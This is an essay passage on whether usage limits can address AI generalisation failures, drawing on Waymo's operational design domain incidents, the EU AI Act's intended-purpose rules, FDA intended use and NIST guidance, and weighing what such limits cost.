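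Local testing is also hardest for the sites with the fewest resources. A large university hospital can collect 139 cases in several groups and employ statisticians to study them, but a rural clinic can do neither. If every site has to validate a system itself, poor sites will either go without it or use it untested. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, favour local testing but warn that repeatedly leaving out regions with little data may perpetuate global health inequity. (Leo Celi also co-wrote the article that calls generalisability a myth.)

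Sharing results would reduce this burden, and it could make outside tests useful even to a firm believer in local validity. Suppose a clinic has only 40 true cases and the system catches 36. On their own, these results are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 80 per cent. The small local test is reassuring if 20 other clinics have measured sensitivities between 87 and 93 per cent, but much less so if their results range from 60 to 97 per cent. The same reasoning applies to a minority group only if the other clinics have published results for that group, and few have.

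## Can limits on where a system may be used solve the problem?

If nobody has shown that a system works in some setting, the simplest precaution is not to use it there. To address emergent bias, Friedman and Nissenbaum advised designing for the settings in which people will probably use the system, stating its limits if it cannot serve others, and acting when the setting changes. Stated limits are now central to AI regulation. Automated driving has some of the best records of how they work, because the limits are detailed and companies must report many of their failures.

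### The operational design domain

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain areas, types of road, speeds and weather. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a safety record supports conclusions only about the domain it comes from, and that extending those conclusions to other domains requires more evidence.

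Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo's permit in northern California used to cover only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, and in the south it could operate mainly within Los Angeles. On 21 November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a much larger area. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* lists San Diego and Sacramento among the additions. The California Public Utilities Commission also had to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which it did in August 2026 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. By November 2026, Waymo had 13 operating areas across the country.

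The California DMV rules also require some local evidence. A company applying for its first permit to deploy driverless cars must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. This local validation can reveal common problems, such as a junction layout that the car handles badly, but it is much less likely to reveal rare ones. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will occur during a 50,000-mile test.

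It is disputed whether a company needs new evidence each time its domain grows. In January 2026 the Public Utilities Commission asked whether operators should renew an attestation that was meant to give new fleets experience on California's roads before they carried passengers. Waymo (2026) opposed this in a filing, arguing that companies already in operation have that experience. Waymo is partly right, since a red light means the same in Sacramento as in San Francisco. But the commission had given freeways as an example of a change that might require a new attestation, and Waymo's cars later failed repeatedly on freeways.

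### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Manufacturers write these reports for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A better warning signal would not have helped, because the car had already detected the danger and responded badly.

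That same day, Waymo narrowed the domain for all 3,791 affected cars. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while its engineers worked on a permanent fix.

This is close to what Friedman and Nissenbaum recommended, and it was possible because Waymo owns every car and controls its software. A company that sells a diagnostic program to 500 hospitals can rarely change every hospital's use of it in an afternoon. But the limit came only after the failure. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day. A rule tied to official warnings might have kept the car off that road.

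### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software update. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, so some calculated that they were in the school bus's way and moved off.

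Waymo's software had changed, although the streets and buses were familiar. An NHTSA notice about the first incident the agency investigated records that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the faulty update, so those miles were evidence about earlier software. A system can change in this way and still comply with a limit that specifies only places, roads and weather.

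A short test drive would probably have missed the fault too. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all within about seven weeks, when its fleet was driving around two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4 per cent chance of producing one. Citations leave out incidents that the police did not see, but even if the true number was ten times higher, the test would have missed the fault about two times in three. A test designed around stopped school buses would have been far more informative than extra miles of ordinary driving.

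Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and reported no collisions from the fault. But in January 2026 the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began examining further incidents in Austin, Texas, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened an inquiry that November into whether the update had solved the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

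Waymo could have operated in a narrower domain. An email from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentions a letter containing a list of 19 incidents in Austin and a request that Waymo stop operating at certain times. Keeping the cars away from school buses during the school run would have protected children without anyone having to find the software fault, though passengers would have lost the service at those hours.

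### A power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But by about five in the afternoon there were so many requests that the replies came late. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

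The new condition was that hundreds of cars needed help at once, though no single car faced anything very unusual. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, every car gets a prompt reply. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five minutes. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution that suited its smaller fleet, but they caused trouble at the larger scale.

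Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. An operational design domain usually has the same weakness, because it describes the conditions around one car and leaves out what the rest of the fleet is doing.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among 829 cars. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and in more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The remaining stops match the authority's count of at least 63 cars that people had to move by hand.

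Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. California has also changed its rules, and ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that local officials will be able to close areas to driverless cars electronically during an emergency. Such a limit can cover conditions that nobody listed in advance, if somebody recognises the emergency in time.

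### Lifting a limit too soon

Waymo let its cars drive on freeways in 5 of its 13 areas. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later reports, Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
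| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| The following days | Three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California | The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November |

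Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also issued two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

The limits worked while they were in force, but Waymo lifted them on evidence that turned out to be too weak. "Freeway" was also too broad a category, because the same stretch of road may be open one day and full of workers the next, and a permit based on road type covers both. The DMV's order will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, much as the Supreme Court of Canada put it on the prison service in *Ewert*.

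These incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says its data confirm that it is making roads safer, and a system can have fewer crashes on average and still be unusually bad at recognising cones. Lin and colleagues explain that a count of incidents means little unless we also know how many opportunities there were for them to occur. They describe a better study, which compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. But they argue that even this kind of study supports no general conclusion beyond the conditions it matched.

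### Children and other pedestrians

Failures of this sort endanger some people more than others. Errors near school buses put children at risk, and those in construction zones endanger workers. This difference comes from exposure and would exist even if the cars detected all pedestrians equally well.

Restricting where a system is used may not solve the problem. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. At night, detection rates also differed between men and women. These research models used only camera images, whereas Waymo's cars also use lasers and radar. The results are therefore a reason to test commercial systems, but they do not show that those systems have the same gaps. Children's smaller size makes them harder to detect, which may explain part of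 the difference but does not reduce the danger to them.

Crash reports are unlikely to show whether self-driving cars detect adults sooner than children. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. This crash alone does not show whether the car would have detected an adult sooner. Even a large number of crashes would not reveal a gap in detection unless researchers also knew how many children and adults the cars had passed, and in what circumstances. Researchers could test this directly by placing dummies of different sizes behind the same parked car and measuring when the system first detects each one.

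### Intended purpose in European law

In medicine and employment, the usual counterpart of an operational design domain is a statement of intended use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. The definition covers what the provider says in advertising as well as in instructions and technical documents, so a company that advertises a system for every hospital in Europe cannot rely on a footnote restricting it to one hospital.

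The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and education. Article 10(4) requires their training and test data to take account of the specific features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends them to be used. A company that trained a hiring system on French CVs and wanted to sell it in Poland would have to consider how Polish careers and qualifications differ.

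Article 42(1) gives providers an incentive to train and test a system on data that reflect the intended setting, because the system is then presumed to meet Article 10(4). The presumption does not cover the Act's separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It also gives limited protection to small groups. A hospital's own records reflect its setting very well but may include too few members of a minority to show whether the system works for them.

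Other articles carry the limits through to use:

- Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups.
- Under Article 26, deployers, meaning the organisations that use a system, must follow the instructions and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must also make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
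- Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

The last rule addresses transfer context bias, the use of a system outside the settings it was meant for. It makes the person who puts the system to that new use responsible for doing so. An employer who turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants could not simply blame the chatbot's maker.

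For a few uses, the law itself sets the limit, and providers cannot avoid it by writing better instructions. Mukundan and colleagues cite the Act's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial data, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's stated reasons for the ban include the technology's scientific weaknesses, one of which is that it does not generalise well.

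The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It is therefore too early to know how strictly regulators will read Article 10(4), including how closely data must match a setting to "reflect" it.

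### Intended use in the United States

American law has long regulated medical devices by their intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale for a stated purpose and often for stated patients, and a major change to that purpose generally requires a new review. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, for use with a named camera model in adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues found with their retinal models that the type of camera can matter a great deal.

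These limits restrict sellers more than users. The FDA does not generally regulate how doctors practise medicine, so a doctor may use an authorised device on patients outside its stated use. This "off-label" use has clear benefits for patients whom companies may never pay to study, such as small children and people with rare diseases. But it also means that doctors can regularly use a system on kinds of patients nobody has tested it on.

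The FDA judges a device's intended use by the maker's objective intent, which it can infer from advertising, the product's design and the way the company sells it. A maker that labels a device "adults only" but sends its sales staff to children's hospitals could therefore be found to intend it for children. Under a 2021 rule, however, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its device off-label is not enough on its own to show that it intends that use. A company can therefore profit from a use it knows about and has never tested, as long as it does not encourage that use. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well.

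The United States has no general law like the EU's Act, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In MEASURE 2.5, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate before deployment that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its performance may fail to generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Mukundan and colleagues note that NIST's accompanying guidance also recommends a response when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. Because the framework is voluntary, developers have less reason to follow it when their evidence is weak.

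Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write a document called a validity case, stating the exact claim it makes about people, the evidence for it and the uses that evidence permits. If the justification later failed, the validity case would require the institution to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim, and might require it to reconsider past decisions. An ordinary list of limitations need not lead to any of these steps. The proposal also covers changes in how a model's output is interpreted. For example, an employer might have good evidence that a model predicts how long people stay in a job. If it treats a low score as a sign of laziness, it goes beyond that evidence, even if it still uses the model in the same setting.

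### When a limit cannot be enforced

Waymo can enforce many of its limits because a computer can check them. For example, a car can use a map to tell whether it is on a freeway. "Do not use on patients unlike those in the training data" is much harder to follow, because a doctor does not know which differences affect the model's output, and the model may not detect them.

People also ignore limits they understand. A busy clinic with one diagnostic program may use it on a 17-year-old even if the label says 18 and over, and the program will probably still give an answer. If that goes well, the staff may try it on a 15-year-old. Each good result seems to justify another small step, although a few successes are weak evidence. The maker could have the program require a date of birth and block results for anyone under 18. This would enforce a limit on age but not one on frailty, which the clinic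 may not record.

Limits are even harder to set for general-purpose models, because their makers sell them for almost everything. A limit such as "not for hiring" is clear, but it also rules out harmless uses, like improving the wording of a job advertisement. Karvonen and Marks found that small changes to a hiring prompt can bring back a racial gap, so a limit based on evidence would have to be much more detailed, and nobody could list every safe prompt.

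The EU regulates the particular use and makes whoever creates that use responsible, such as an employer who sets up a chatbot to reject job applicants. This is sensible because the employer chooses the prompt, the threshold and the applicants. But the employer did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect them. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A provider could put that exclusion in its terms, keep selling to employers and leave them with duties they cannot fulfil.

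A maker may state a narrow limit honestly or evasively, and the wording alone may not show which. "Tested only on adults" is useful information, but "For adults only" may be evasive if a third of the maker's customers are children's clinics. A regulator can compare the stated limits with the maker's advertising, customers and logged cases. If the maker can see that people often exceed a limit, the regulator could reasonably require it to either test the system for that use or prevent it. Gaps would remain, because a maker of open models may have no logs.

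### What a limit costs

A limit may protect some people but disadvantage others. California's freeway ban protects construction workers but makes passengers' journeys longer. In medicine, a limit often protects and disadvantages the same people. A label that excludes children protects them from wrong diagnoses, but it also keeps them from benefiting from a system that might have worked well for them.

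Whether the exclusion does more good than harm depends on the care people would otherwise get. Suppose a program for detecting treatable eye damage has never been tested in a certain region, and experts think it would catch between 50 and 90 per cent of cases there. Consider three places in the region, each with 1,000 cases:

| Current care | Cases found now | Cases the program would find |
|---|---|---|
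| A city where specialists examine everyone | 950 | 500 to 900 |
| A town where nurses examine everyone | 650 | 500 to 900 |
| A district with no screening | 0 | 500 to 900 |

Replacing the specialists would be a mistake at any figure in the range. In the district with no screening, the program would find hundreds of cases that now go unnoticed, even if it performed as badly as the experts fear. The decision depends on the unknown figure only in the town, so a local test would be most valuable there. A single limit for the whole region would be wrong for at least one of these places.

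Mukundan and colleagues support a similar rule. They argue that uncertainty should restrict a use if its justification depends on which of the remaining possibilities is true, but need not prevent a use that is justified in all of them. They also hold that a benefit should count in favour of an intrusive system only to the extent that evidence supports the inference behind it. Applied strictly, this would give no weight to the hope that an untested system will help. The district's case still holds because it relies only on the bottom of the range, provided the experts have good grounds for believing that the program will catch at least half the cases.

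The table also leaves out some harms. False alarms could send healthy people on long journeys to a specialist, as happened with unreadable photographs in Thailand. Some people the program wrongly clears may ignore later symptoms. Finding 500 cases does little good if the district has nowhere to treat them. A lack of good alternatives can also become an excuse for giving poor people inferior systems indefinitely, when the money might have trained more nurses.

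Limits can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that was missing when the limits were set, much as a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a label excludes children, the maker can continue to cite the lack of evidence about them. One remedy is to make the limit temporary and require data collection. The town could run a silent trial of the program for six months, recording its output without using it in care, so that no patient would receive less care than before. California already does something similar by requiring test miles under a separate permit before driverless service begins.

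Such tests cost money, and a maker has little commercial reason to pay for a study of a small or poor group. Excluding a group for a year while researchers collect evidence is a reasonable precaution. If the exclusion lasts for decades because studying the group would not be profitable, it itself becomes a systematic disadvantage, even though every user has obeyed the label.
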